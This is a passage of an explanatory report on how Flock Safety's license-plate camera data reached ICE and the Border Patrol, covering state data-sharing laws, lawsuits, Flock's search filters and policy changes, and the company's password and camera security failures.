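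The records show that the Border Patrol searched at least ten networks in Washington that had no direct sharing arrangement with it. They don't establish how, because the sharing reports lack the dated history of each department's National Lookup setting. The logs also leave out search results. However, Mukilteo had an account in 2024 but no working cameras until April 30, 2025, and Mill Creek had no working cameras until September 29, so federal searches logged in those cities before those dates returned nothing from their cameras.

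### About 200 searches and thousands of entries

Flock told Wyden that CBP ran about 200 searches in its pilot. UWCHR counted thousands of Border Patrol searches in the Washington logs alone. Much of the apparent conflict arises because Flock and UWCHR were counting different things.

Because each nationwide search leaves an entry in every network audit it reaches, the entries multiply quickly. 404 Media later examined searches by a Florida agency that each covered more than 5,000 networks. If CBP ran 200 searches and every one of them reached all 17 of UWCHR's agencies, their logs together would contain

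200 searches × 17 logs = 3,400 entries.

Adding up the logs would give thousands of Border Patrol entries even if Flock's figure were exactly right. The true total would be below 3,400 because several logs stop before the pilot ended.

Adding up logs cannot explain a high count in a single log, however, because one search should appear there only once. Spokane County's log contains 186 Border Patrol searches, and it ends on June 23. By then the pilot had run for 46 of its 108 days. At the same pace, the county would have logged about 437 by August 24:

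186 ÷ 46 × 108 ≈ 437.

That is more than twice Flock's figure and is probably too low, since UWCHR found that the Border Patrol searched more often in July and August than before.

The HSI numbers match much more closely. RANGE Media found 182 HSI searches in the same log, and Flock reported about 175. HSI's pilot was over by May 1, so the log covers all of it. The close match suggests that HSI ran nearly all of its searches nationwide and that Flock counted searches in much the same way as they are recorded in the log. It also makes the CBP shortfall harder to explain by a difference in counting methods.

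One possible explanation is that Flock's figure for CBP stops well before the end of the pilot. In the logs of Lake Stevens, Marysville and Mukilteo, The Daily Herald found at least 200 Border Patrol searches in May and June, and at least 175 by DHS from March to May. Both numbers are close to the ones Flock gave Wyden, although the Herald's totals may count the same search in more than one city. Flock has not said what period its figure covers, and it may also have left out repeat searches for the same car. The appearance of the same search in many cities' logs accounts for most of the difference between 200 and "thousands", but may not account for all of it. UWCHR does not give the number of separate Border Patrol searches, which could be found by matching entries across towns by user and time.

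Some direct federal searches also took place outside the pilots. The Herald found at least 1,905 searches between April and June by the Postal Inspection Service, the law enforcement branch of the US Postal Service. The inspection service is on neither Flock's list of pilots nor Wyden's, but several Washington agencies shared their cameras with it one-to-one. It usually investigates mail theft and drugs sent by post, but that spring the Washington Post reported that it had joined a DHS task force to find and deport immigrants.

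### What ICE had

ICE had no contract with Flock. Neither Wyden's letter nor Flock's list of pilots includes an account for ERO, the ICE branch that carries out deportations. HSI, ICE's investigative branch, could search Flock's cameras directly from March 3 to May 1, 2025. HSI agents gave reasons in Spokane County's log such as "Human trafficking", but also "officer safety" and "investigative", often without a case number. Many HSI staff were working on deportations by then, so the vaguer entries could concern either crimes or deportations.

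Outside those two months, ICE got Flock data through local police who ran searches for the agency. 404 Media correctly reported on May 27 that ICE had no direct access, although ICE had had it four weeks earlier.

Flock Safety now answers "No" to the question of whether it shares data with ICE, and says it does not work with the agency. Further down the same page, it lists the HSI pilot. The answer also leaves out the Border Patrol, which is part of CBP rather than ICE and had direct access for nearly twice as long as HSI.

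## State data-sharing laws tested in 2025

Whether a police department broke the law when its Flock data reached ICE or the Border Patrol depended mainly on its state. Two kinds of state law applied. Plate-data laws regulate who may receive the records and, in some states, for what purpose. Non-cooperation laws, often called sanctuary laws, limit the help local police may give to civil immigration enforcement, which concerns a person's right to be in the country rather than a crime.

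California and Illinois already had laws on license-plate data when the Danville log came out in May 2025, and Virginia's took effect that summer. Police in Washington state worked under the Keep Washington Working Act of 2019, a non-cooperation law that does not mention license plates. The table compares four provisions: section 1798.90.55 of the California Civil Code, part of the 2015 law SB 34; the Illinois General Assembly's *User of automated license plate readers; prohibitions*, in force since January 2024; the police section of the Washington act, in the Revised Code of Washington's *Immigration and citizenship status*; and the Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*.

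| State | Who is bound | What is forbidden | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Public agencies | Sharing plate data with anyone except another "public agency" | People who suffer harm can sue |
| Illinois | Anyone who owns or operates a plate reader | Sharing data for immigration or abortion enforcement; sharing with out-of-state police who have not promised in writing to avoid both uses | None |
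| Washington | State and local police | Giving federal immigration authorities nonpublic personal information in a noncriminal matter | None |
| Virginia | Police and their vendors; for willful misuse, any person | Searching for any purpose not on a short list; sharing with state, federal or private databases elsewhere | Class 1 misdemeanor, the state's most serious class; prosecutors cannot use the evidence |

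California's right to sue has since become harder to use. In July 2026 a San Diego appeals court held that collecting plate data is not harm in itself (California Courts Newsroom, 2026, *San Diego appeals court finds that license plate data collection alone*). The ACLU and EFF have asked the state's supreme court to review the case, arguing that the appeals court wrongly added an "actual harm" requirement to SB 34 (King, 2026, *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*). If the ruling stands, a driver whose car merely turned up in a search run for ICE might have no claim.

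### One search in four states

Officers in Dallas have run searches for ICE that reached cameras in three of the four states. Logs from Capitola in California, Danville in Illinois and Mukilteo in Washington all contain Dallas searches marked "ICE+ERO".

California police clearly break SB 34 when they share license-plate data with Texas police, provided that Texas police do not count as a "public agency", a point one California city disputes in court. The law has no exception for data shared for a good reason, and a department can break it without knowing that ICE is involved. On that reading, if Capitola's police let Dallas police search their cameras, they broke the law even if the Dallas officer was looking for a murderer.

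The California ban does not apply to the Dallas officer, who works for an agency in another state, or to Flock, which is not a public agency. SB 34 also expressly lets departments store their data with a hosting company. Flock might have a separate duty under the law. *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Petition*, a brief the California Attorney General's Office filed in January 2026, notes that SB 34 requires "ALPR operators" to protect plate data from unauthorized access, and that the term includes businesses. It is debatable whether Flock or the police department "operates" a leased camera.

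Unlike the officer in Dallas, California officers who search license-plate data on ICE's behalf may lawfully receive data from other California departments. But they may not pass the results on to ICE, because the state law's definition of a public agency excludes federal agencies.

The Illinois case depends first on whether Dallas signed a written declaration before searching Danville's cameras. Danville had said that outside police had to make such a promise. If Danville allowed the search without one, it broke the law, whatever the search was for. If Dallas did sign, the question is whether Danville shared its data "for the purpose of" immigration enforcement, which depends partly on what the department knew. A department has a good defense if it opened its cameras for ordinary police work and never saw the search, but a much weaker one if it read "ICE+ERO" in its log and left the access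 on.

Dallas would have broken its promise, but the Illinois statute sets no consequence for doing so. Flock faces more legal risk in Illinois than in California because the Illinois ban applies to any person or entity that owns or operates a plate reader, and Flock owns the cameras it leases.

Washington's law is the hardest to apply to the Dallas search. It restricts only what the state's police give to federal immigration authorities, and Mukilteo's police would have given their data to police in Texas. It doesn't bind Flock or the Dallas officer. The statute doesn't mention indirect sharing, though someone could argue that a department that knew the data was going to ICE had provided it through a middleman. The ban also covers only noncriminal matters and only personal information about an individual, and Flock's records contain no names.

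The act applies more naturally to a Washington officer who runs a search for ICE, or to a department that knowingly gives the Border Patrol an open connection. UWCHR found examples of both, though some departments denied having approved the connection. Whether the ten departments with "back-door" searches broke the act would depend on whether a department can "provide" data to an agency it did not know had access.

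Another, more broadly worded section of the Revised Code of Washington bars state agencies from using their equipment or staff to help enforce laws that target residents solely for their immigration status. A shared camera is plainly equipment, but the section applies to state agencies, and the cameras in question belonged to city police and county sheriffs.

The police section of the Keep Washington Working Act has no penalty, so enforcement has relied on persuasion. The legislature told the state attorney general to publish model policies for police. In August 2023, the Washington Attorney General's Office raised concerns about Kent's compliance in a letter to the city attorney, *City of Kent's Compliance with the Keep Washington Working Act* (2023).

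The Dallas search is unlawful in Virginia on two grounds. Police there may search plate data only to investigate a suspected crime under Virginia or local law, or to find people who are missing, endangered or involved in human trafficking. (They may also receive alerts about stolen cars and people with outstanding warrants.) The permitted search purposes don't include immigration enforcement or investigating a murder in Texas. Virginia police also may not share data with another state's databases. They may let another law enforcement agency search their records, but only for the permitted purposes and if that agency follows the rest of the statute.

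A Virginia department that misunderstood a setting would have broken the sharing rule without committing a crime, because the misdemeanor requires willful and intentional misuse. The offense applies to "any person", which could include the Dallas officer or a Flock employee. But to charge the officer, a Virginia prosecutor would have to pursue someone in Texas for a search made there. The evidence rule stops Virginia prosecutors from using the results of an unlawful search but does not mention federal immigration courts.

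Virginia's law does more than the other three to regulate vendors. The state's purchasing office may approve a plate-reader system only if the vendor certifies that it will share data only when the police customer asks it to for a permitted purpose. The law also restricts Virginia officers' own searches. That spring, before it took effect, Chesterfield County ran three searches at the request of immigration authorities. Each would now require a suspected Virginia crime.

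But the same statute exempts plate data and search logs from Virginia's public records law, so a request like the one that produced the Danville log would fail there. Instead, departments must audit their own searches at least every 30 days and publish a yearly report on the number and purposes of searches, the outside agencies with access, and any known misuse. The Illinois and Washington statutes require less, but Virginia's still leaves the police to find and report their own violations. In Danville and Mukilteo, outsiders found the searches for ICE before the police did.

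### The Illinois audit

Alexi Giannoulias, the Illinois secretary of state, championed the state's license-plate data law in 2023. In June 2025 he announced that out-of-state police had illegally used Illinois cameras for searches related to immigration and abortion, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says*. The Johnson County abortion search prompted him to audit Flock.

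When Giannoulias announced CBP's access to Illinois data on August 25, he also reported that Flock lacked adequate safeguards to stop out-of-state police from breaking Illinois law. He ordered the company to cut off CBP's access and said its actions "put them in direct violation of Illinois law" (Adams, 2025, *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*).

The statute supports the finding on CBP less clearly than that statement suggests. It forbids sharing data with "any state or local jurisdiction" for immigration enforcement, but CBP is a federal agency. The rule on written declarations does not obviously cover CBP either, because the statute defines a law enforcement agency as one that enforces state, county or municipal laws or holds people in custody. A court might still decide that lawmakers who banned sharing data with a Texas sheriff for immigration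 enforcement could not have meant to allow sharing it with the Border Patrol. WAND, an Illinois television station, described the access as a violation of the Trust Act, the state's non-cooperation law, but Giannoulias's statement, as printed by Citizen Newspaper Group, referred to a law his office had initiated, which is the plate-data law.

Adams's complaint about out-of-state police has a firmer basis in the law's text. He found 14 Illinois departments whose transparency portals listed their sharing partners. Together, those departments shared data with 551 agencies outside the state, including police in Texas, Oklahoma and Missouri. The statewide total is probably higher, since EFF had confirmed that about 90 Illinois police departments used Flock. Every out-of-state police force on the 14 lists had to sign a declaration before it could lawfully receive Illinois data, but Adams does not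 report how many had done so. The lists also included federal bodies, such as the Postal Inspection Service and an Air Force base, to which the declaration rule may not apply.

Flock accepted part of the criticism, and its chief legal officer blamed a communication error in an interview for ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. But a spokesperson told Adams that Flock disagreed with Giannoulias's legal conclusions. The spokesperson also said the company knew of no continuing investigation, although Giannoulias's office said it was still investigating and had been in talks with the state attorney general.

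Giannoulias had no penalty to impose, so he urged local police to look closely at their relationship with Flock. By the time Adams's article appeared on August 27, Evanston had switched off its cameras and begun to cancel its contract, a bigger loss for Flock than any the statute could have imposed.

### California sues El Cajon

California police departments were sharing plate data with other states long before the dispute over ICE. In 2022, the news site inewsource found that five of San Diego County's ten law enforcement agencies did so (inewsource, 2025). One was in Escondido, whose city attorney argued that SB 34's definition of a "public agency" included police in other states. Escondido later changed its practice. The Marin County sheriff settled a lawsuit with the ACLU by agreeing to share only within California and to pay $49,000 in legal fees.

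In October 2023, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent every police agency in the state a bulletin advising that SB 34 prohibits sharing license-plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies. Some departments kept sharing it, and in early 2024 EFF and California's ACLU affiliates urged Bonta to take action against them.

El Cajon, a city east of San Diego, was not among the five in 2022. Its police used a different company's plate readers at the time and did not share the data. After moving to Flock, they gave more than 100 agencies outside California access to their records, including agencies in Alabama, Florida, Ohio and Texas. The department listed these agencies on its transparency portal, which by January 2026 showed over 682,000 vehicles detected in the previous 30 days.

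Bonta's office wrote to the department in August 2024, spoke to the city attorney by phone in June 2025 and wrote again that August asking for confirmation that the sharing would stop. The city did not reply by the September deadline. On October 3, Bonta sued the city, its police department and its police chief, Jeremiah Larson. He asked the San Diego Superior Court to declare that SB 34 forbids the sharing and to order it stopped. He did not seek a fine or sue Flock. His office noted in its brief that Flock's settings let other California departments limit their sharing to agencies within the state.

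El Cajon's sharing appears to have been deliberate. National Lookup was disabled in California, so the city's outside partners presumably had access through one-to-one sharing. The city also defended the practice publicly. Larson said that "data sharing and interagency cooperation keeps our communities safer", and a police lieutenant told inewsource that shared data had helped catch suspects in two cases, one in Florida and one in Texas. These cases are a reason to want such sharing, but they don't affect whether SB 34 allows it.

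SB 34 defines a public agency as "the state, any city, county, or city and county", or one of their agencies, including police. El Cajon maintains that this covers police in other states but not federal agencies. The wording gives some support for including police in other states, since "any city" is not expressly limited to California.

Bonta's office answers that "the state" can only mean California, and that the cities and counties in the same phrase are therefore Californian too. Lawmakers adopted the present wording in July 2015, replacing "every state agency and every local agency" in an earlier draft of the bill. The office also relies on the sentence before the sharing ban, which requires a public agency to hear public comment before it starts using plate readers. California cannot order a city in Texas to hold a hearing, so "public agency" in that sentence must mean a Californian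 one. This argument is strong because El Cajon needs the same defined term to have a wider meaning in the next sentence. The city could reply that California's orders bind only Californian agencies, whatever the definition, but it would still have to explain why a law meant to protect drivers' privacy would let their data go to police it cannot control.

The brief also cites SB 274, which California lawmakers passed in September 2025. It would have limited this kind of sharing to agencies within the state and required the attorney general's office to audit plate searches, but the governor vetoed it for budgetary reasons. Bonta's office treats the bill as proof that lawmakers shared the office's reading of SB 34, but it is weak evidence, since lawmakers may have written the limit into a new bill because the old law was unclear.

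Bonta presented the lawsuit as a defense of immigrants against the Trump administration's deportation campaign, but the brief does not identify any search of El Cajon's cameras for ICE. Legally, Bonta does not need to identify one, because the ban applies to every out-of-state recipient. The brief argues that outside agencies can pass the data on to federal agents and that California has no control over it once it leaves the state. Capitola's log is better evidence of that danger.

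The court had scheduled a hearing for February 2026. *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta* (Coffey, 2026) reports that the case was ongoing in late October. Three years after Bonta's bulletin, El Cajon was still disputing the meaning of SB 34.

### Opposite duties in one database

The Dallas officer's search would raise no legal problem in much of the country. Many states allow local police to help ICE, and some require it. Florida, for example, has required its police since 2019 to use their best efforts to support federal immigration enforcement. CalMatters (2025), writing about El Cajon, noted that once plate data leaves California, agencies in states with very different policies on immigrants and abortion can use it.

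The sheriff's office in Brevard County, Florida, was among the agencies with access to El Cajon's cameras. If ICE asked a deputy there to find a car, Florida law would favor running the search, and El Cajon's records could appear in the results. California law would not require the deputy to leave them out. An Illinois department could ask the same office to promise in writing not to use the department's data for immigration enforcement, but the office would then have to treat Illinois records differently from all the others its deputies search. In 2025 Flock began building such distinctions into its software, starting with its filter for Illinois data.

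## Flock's first response: filters, a federal label and a paused pilot

On June 12, 2025, the day it introduced the filter for Illinois data, Flock Safety announced that it had cut 47 police agencies off from that data since May. Each agency had confirmed in Flock's software that it would obey Illinois law, then run several searches for reasons the law forbids. Flock could identify these agencies only because their officers had typed those reasons when searching.

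A week later, Langley stated the position Flock has held since. He wrote that some local police work with DHS on trafficking or theft, and that some help enforce immigration law where their state allows it. "It is a local decision," he wrote. "Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." He had held this view for years. In a 2022 white paper, Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, quoted an exchange in which Vice News asked Langley whether police could use Flock for immigration purposes. Langley said yes, and that where state law allowed it, Flock "would not be in a position to stop them."

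Flock Safety published Langley's statement with examples of cooperation that most readers would welcome, such as police in Taylor, Michigan, working with HSI on a child sex trafficking case that led to seven arrests. EFF replied that Flock claims credit when shared data solves a case but leaves the blame with local police when they use the same data against immigrants. Langley's argument that a private company should not decide which laws the police enforce is a reasonable answer to part of this criticism.

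But a search across city lines involves two local governments, the one running the search and the one that owns the camera, so calling it a local decision does not settle which should prevail. Over the next seven months, Flock added several controls for camera owners, and it later published a dated list of its changes. These are the main changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Filters on immigration and reproductive-care searches in Illinois and Colorado |
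| July 2025 | The same filters in California; agencies can require case numbers, and Virginia searches must have one |
| August 2025 | Filters in more states; a separate category for federal agencies, which lose statewide and national lookup |
| November 2025 | Any agency in the country can turn the filters on |
| December 2025 | Officers must choose an offense type for every search; network audits show less |
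| January 2026 | Agencies can end all federal sharing with one switch |

### What a keyword filter does

The filter checks the reason an officer gives for a search. If the reason contains a term linked to immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the software skips every network with the filter on, according to Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025). It still searches the other networks.

Flock's filter can catch a prohibited search only if the wording reveals its purpose, although Flock Safety (2025) told Illinois in a July post that the system blocks any search that appears to violate state law. If the Dallas officer who typed "ICE+ERO" in March 2025 had repeated the search that July, the filter should have removed Danville's cameras, but the officer would still have seen results from departments in states without a filter. Replacing "ICE+ERO" with "investigation" would have put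 Danville's cameras back in the search, even though the car and the purpose were the same.

A keyword filter can also block lawful searches. A sheriff's unit in Lowndes County, Georgia, uses "ICE" to mean Interstate Criminal Enforcement, so it would presumably get no Illinois results in an ordinary drug case.

In August 2025 Flock extended the immigration filter to New Jersey, Oregon, Vermont and Washington, bringing the total to seven. It applied the reproductive-care filter in eleven more places that month, plus Washington, D.C. In November it offered both filters to agencies everywhere, but an administrator had to turn them on outside the states where Flock considered the law clear.

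Flock says it does not process, store or log the searches that a filter blocks. In January 2026 it specified that this applies "on the cameras where they are blocked", so the searching agency may still have a record, but the camera's owner apparently does not. If a filter blocks an officer's first search and a second one with a vaguer reason succeeds, the owner's audit shows only the second. The website Have I Been Flocked? mocked this as an invitation to "select another justification and try again."

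The missing entries also make it harder to measure whether the filter works. Where a filter is on, words such as "immigration" should disappear from the network audits even if officers still run searches on ICE's behalf without saying so.

### Wyden's agreement and its withdrawal

Oregon got its filter through Senator Ron Wyden. He learned that the state had no policy on plate readers and no rule requiring police to restrict their sharing settings, so his staff asked Flock for the protections it had given Illinois. Flock agreed. *Wyden Announces Agreement by License Plate Surveillance Tech Company* (2025), a press release from his office, says the protection began on July 25. Flock's list dates the filter to August and mentions Oregon only under immigration, although the agreement also covered abortion.

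Even as written, the agreement was narrow. Police in other states could still search Oregon's shared data for other purposes, and searches by Oregon's own police were not restricted. The agreement would not have applied if an analyst in Medford had run plates for HSI again, as one did in 2021.

Wyden's staff kept asking questions, and on October 16 he withdrew his support. In his letter to Langley, Wyden wrote that the filters were easy to get around and advised local officials to remove Flock's cameras. His main evidence was the searches marked only "investigation", with no case number, which made up more than 14% of the 11.4 million in EFF's data:

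0.14 × 11,400,000 ≈ 1,600,000 searches.

A filter would have let all of these through. Most were probably ordinary police work, but neither Flock nor the cameras' owners could have confirmed that from the entry. Wyden also criticized the case-number setting that had let some officers skip the reason until that August, because a filter cannot check a blank field. Flock had been advertising a case-number option as a safeguard since June. Wyden does not say in his letter whether the two were the same feature, though the dates are consistent with that.

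Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, replied the same day. Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2025), a local news site, reported that he wrote that Wyden's letter "poses a series of hypotheticals" and gave no support for calling abuse inevitable. *Sen. Ron Wyden says he’s concerned*, from the Oregon radio station KLCC, reported that Haley also argued that "credibly alleged abuses" were statistically negligible across 6,000 communities.

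The known cases are a tiny share of all searches. The Danville log held about 4,000 flagged lookups among millions, and many of the flagged ones were legal. But that count includes only searches for which officers wrote down what they were doing. EFF's data contains about 400 times as many searches labeled "investigation." If one in a hundred of these was for ICE, the total would be 16,000, four times the number that started the dispute. Nobody knows the real proportion, so neither Haley nor Wyden can show whether abuse is negligible or common.

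Counting by community is also misleading, because a single nationwide search reaches thousands of communities at once.

### The pause and the federal label

Flock's August changes dealt with a different problem, the federal agencies' own accounts. On August 25, Langley admitted that Flock had "communicated poorly" about its pilots with CBP and HSI. He announced a separate "Federal" category and said federal users would no longer be part of statewide or nationwide lookup. He also put Haley in charge of the effort and promised customers more training on their sharing settings.

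Federal agencies could still ask most departments for one-to-one sharing, but they could not request access to data in California or Virginia. The software now marked each request as federal. In *Policy Pulse: The Work Already Underway* (2025), Josh Thomas wrote for Flock that local officials would now know "exactly who is asking and why."

The Border Patrol probably reached the ten "back-door" departments in Washington through National Lookup, and if so, the August change closed that route. But it did not stop local officers from running searches for ICE, since their accounts were not federal. In *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025), Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, predicted that the pause would "do very little".

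Flock kept some ties to federal agencies. Langley said in his August statement that the pilots were "paused" and presented the new controls as a way to work with federal law enforcement. Flock now describes that announcement as a decision to run no more federal pilots. It still has federal customers, including national parks, military bases and Veterans Affairs hospitals. These customers can ask local police for one-to-one access.

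Flock has also changed its public denials. In August it said that it had no contract with any DHS agency, which was true even while CBP and HSI had trial accounts. In January 2026 it said on its website that it did not work with ICE "or any other sub-agency" of DHS. By October it had removed the words about other DHS agencies and added that ICE had no direct access unless the agencies controlling the data "expressly and deliberately allow it."

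### New rules for search reasons

On October 30, 2025, Flock let agencies remove the search reason from the logs on their public transparency portals, which had always included it. Thomas (2025), in *Policy Pulse: Transparency, Control, and the Path Forward*, explained that officers sometimes typed sensitive details of active cases into that field. Agencies could also add case numbers to the public log, or publish neither reasons nor case numbers.

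In December Flock made officers choose an offense type from a menu before every search. The menu uses categories from the National Incident-Based Reporting System, through which US police report crimes to the FBI. The old text box became optional unless an agency required it or the officer chose "Other", according to *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025).

With the menu, officers could no longer enter a row of dots as the reason for a search. But the officer in Johnson County, Texas, who typed "had an abortion, search for female" could have picked a category instead and typed nothing. Offense types are easier to count than free text, but an auditor learns less from them about any single search.

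Officers also had reason to be careful about what they entered. The ACLU quotes a text message, obtained by reporters at Unraveled, from an officer on a task force with federal agents. He complained that he had lost his access to Flock because someone using a colleague's account may have entered "immigration" and drawn "undue attention." The Houston-area intelligence center later advised officers to be "as vague as permissible."

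Case numbers seem to be a better check, because a supervisor can compare them with real files. EFF objected that an officer can reuse a genuine number for an unrelated search, and the ACLU added that a number means little to outsiders, who cannot see the case file. Both objections are fair, but an auditor could catch a false case number, whereas an entry such as "investigation" gives an auditor nothing to compare. Outside Virginia, Flock let each agency decide whether to require case numbers until August 2026, when it made them mandatory. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) describes the other changes Flock made at that time.

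In June 2025 Flock had also promised an AI tool, due by the end of the year, that would alert administrators to suspicious searches. The company's list of safeguards, which runs through February 2026, does not include the tool.

### Who should check the searches

Flock argues that oversight should be left to the police because its customers own the data and, unlike Flock, answer to elected officials. Its chief communications officer told reporters that "it is not Flock's job to police the police." When UWCHR later reported on the Border Patrol's searches in October 2025, Flock replied in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) that working with federal agencies was "wholly up to" each department and that every customer had complete control over its sharing.

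Wyden quoted that remark as proof of a "see-no-evil approach". In the Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff’s Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025), Dave Maass of EFF made the related complaint that Flock required no link to an actual case, so "they're setting up a system where it's impossible for somebody to audit it."

Departments did not always check even their own officers' searches. An officer in Waukesha, Wisconsin, entered a single period as the reason for nearly 400 searches. The police department gave him extra training after the Examiner asked about it.

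Flock was in a better position to look because it holds every customer's logs. In Illinois it had used them to find and remove 47 agencies. After the Johnson County story, it also searched all its records for abortion cases and reported "not a single credible case" of police using the system to find women seeking care. The ACLU pointed out that such an audit could find only the searches that officers had logged as abortion-related. Still, Flock had shown that it could police its customers when it chose to, which makes it harder to treat oversight as a purely local job.

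Not every customer had the control that Flock described. Officials in Santa Cruz, California, told Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, that Flock had notified the city that its system had "unintentionally allowed" police outside California to search the city's data. Flock said it had since shut off national search for California and added filters. A spokesperson told Gioino that the company had "hard-coded guardrails" against immigration searches in the state.

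The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a civilian oversight body, described a similar failure in another California city. A "silently enabled" nationwide setting had given federal agencies, including the ATF and the Air Force, access to the city's plate data. Statewide lookup had also been on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras since installation, and more than 250 California agencies had used it to run about 600,000 unauthorized searches. The police chief turned off all 30 cameras in February 2026. The board's account is secondhand, but the Santa Cruz admission came from Flock.

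### Florida's wildlife officers

In January 2026, with all of these changes in place, police at the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission, who normally deal with boating, hunting and endangered species, ran 38 Flock searches for immigration reasons. The searches appear in that month's network audit from Ball State University in Indiana. The journalist David Covucci obtained the audit and gave it to 404 Media. The resulting article, *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*, is undated, but Ban the Cams, a site that opposes the cameras, posted a summary of it on April 8, 2026.

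Each search covered more than 5,000 networks. The stated reasons included "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E." and "Immigration (criminal) - General Criminal Investigation". A spokesperson for Governor Ron DeSantis confirmed that the commission works with ICE and said this was not unusual. At least nine other agencies, including the Texas Department of Public Safety and the Tennessee Highway Patrol, also ran immigration searches that reached Ball State's cameras that month.

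This was new for the wildlife police. An earlier review of Flock logs, republished in Government Technology's *Florida Highway Patrol Tapping Private Surveillance Raises Alarm*, had found one immigration search by the agency in about a year. The state's highway patrol had run more than 250 immigration searches in under eight weeks in the spring of 2025. That August, DeSantis enrolled nearly 800 wildlife officers in the 287(g) program, which gave them some of ICE's powers.

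In most places, none of Flock's safeguards applied to these searches. The officers were not federal users, so the August restrictions did not affect them. They stated their purpose openly, since officers in Florida have little reason to hide it. A filter should have kept them out of Illinois and the other filtered states. Consistent with that, the searches reached fewer networks than the Dallas and Johnson County searches in the spring of 2025, which each reached more than 6,600. Departments leaving National Lookup would also have lowered the number, and the audit does not show how much each cause contributed.

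Flock told 404 Media that it blocks such searches where cooperating with immigration enforcement is illegal, and that elsewhere it lets customers decide. Stanley replied that the growth of 287(g) had made the question of direct federal access "almost moot", because so many local police now work closely with ICE.

Twin Falls, Idaho, shows that a customer's choice could have little effect if nobody changed the Flock settings. The city's police had had a policy against immigration work for more than 30 years, and their Flock portal listed immigration enforcement as a prohibited use. Lieutenant Steven Gassert told the Idaho Capital Sun that they also turned down requests for access from the FBI and immigration authorities every week. Yet Termite (2026) reported in *Immigration searches were conducted on Twin Falls Flock network* that police elsewhere, including Florida wildlife officers, searched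 the city's cameras for immigration purposes at least 631 times in March, May and June 2026.

Flock had offered its optional filter to every department the previous November. If Twin Falls had turned it on, a search marked "Immigration (civil/administrative)" should not have reached the city's cameras or its log. The department had apparently left the filter off and National Lookup on. Gassert said none of the searches returned a record from Twin Falls, but that the system would have sent one automatically if a camera had photographed the car. The department left National Lookup on July 22, two days after the newspaper asked about the searches, though Gassert said these searches in particular were not the reason.

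## November 2025 to January 2026: stolen logins and exposed live cameras

On November 3, 2025, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to investigate Flock's security. Wyden's October letter had dealt mainly with police and federal agents, while this one was largely about unauthorized users, such as hackers and foreign spies. The two lawmakers complained that Flock did not require police to use multi-factor authentication (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2025).

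Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone app, so a thief who has only the password cannot get in. Flock offered MFA but told Congress in October that it did not require it. Its MFA options included codes sent by text message, which criminals can intercept or trick users into typing on a fake login page. Flock had no built-in support for the stronger methods that resist such tricks and that federal agencies must use.

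A stolen Flock password could be unusually valuable because one officer's login could give access to plate records from much of the country through National Lookup. Even a department that protected its own accounts well was exposed if it shared records nationally and another department's accounts were poorly protected.

### At least 35 stolen accounts

Congressional staff found stolen passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts using a public search tool run by the cybersecurity company Hudson Rock. The tool checks for accounts exposed by infostealers, malware that copies passwords from infected computers. 404 Media also found government users' Flock credentials exposed by infostealers, as it reported in *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections*. Benn Jordan, a YouTuber who tests surveillance technology near Atlanta, gave the lawmakers a screenshot of a Russian-language crime forum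 where Flock accounts appeared to be for sale.

This is good evidence that criminals had Flock passwords, but not that anyone used them. The lawmakers did not say how many of the 35 accounts belonged to police, and a homeowners association's login would not open police cameras. Some accounts may also have had multi-factor authentication (MFA). But a search made with a stolen password would appear in the audit under the officer's account, so it would be easy to miss.

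In the letter's clearest case of misuse, a federal drug agent ran immigration searches on the account of a local detective in Palos Heights, Illinois. The detective confirmed that members of his task force commonly used his login. According to a memo by the deputy chief, the department turned on multi-factor authentication (MFA) only after a 404 Media reporter identified the password sharing. Wyden and Krishnamoorthi argued that MFA would have made the detective approve each login from a new computer. That might have alerted him to searches he didn't know about, although an officer who shares his password may also approve a colleague's login without asking why.

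Flock Safety's fact sheet, *Security Claims & Facts*, responded to the criticism by saying that the company had made MFA the default for all users in November 2024 and had then contacted thousands of police agencies to help them enable it. It said the "vast majority" of police customers now used either MFA or single sign-on, which lets officers log in through their department's own system. It also said there was "zero evidence" that foreign actors had ever had access. But MFA was still optional, and Palos Heights did not have it when the agent ran his searches in January 2025. Flock made MFA mandatory for everyone in August 2026, as Langley (2026) announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*.

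The lawmakers believed that Flock's failure to require MFA was probably an unfair business practice under federal law. They cited FTC cases against Uber, Chegg, Drizly and Blackbaud. All four ended in settlements, according to *Wyden, Krishnamoorthi Urge FTC to Investigate Surveillance Tech Company*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden. The cases therefore show how the FTC has read the law rather than how a court would. Neither the FTC nor Flock responded to Smalley's request for comment for *Lawmakers ask FTC to probe Flock Safety’s cybersecurity practices*.

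### Live video without a login

In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras were streaming to the open internet without requiring a password. Condors are video cameras that can turn, tilt and zoom. Unlike Flock's plate readers, they can follow people and zoom in on their faces, either automatically or under an operator's control.

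Jordan found the first exposed cameras and shared them with Jon Gaines, a security researcher, who found more. Anyone who reached one could watch its live feed and download 30 days of recordings. 404 Media reported that a stranger could also read the camera's logs, run diagnostics and change its settings.

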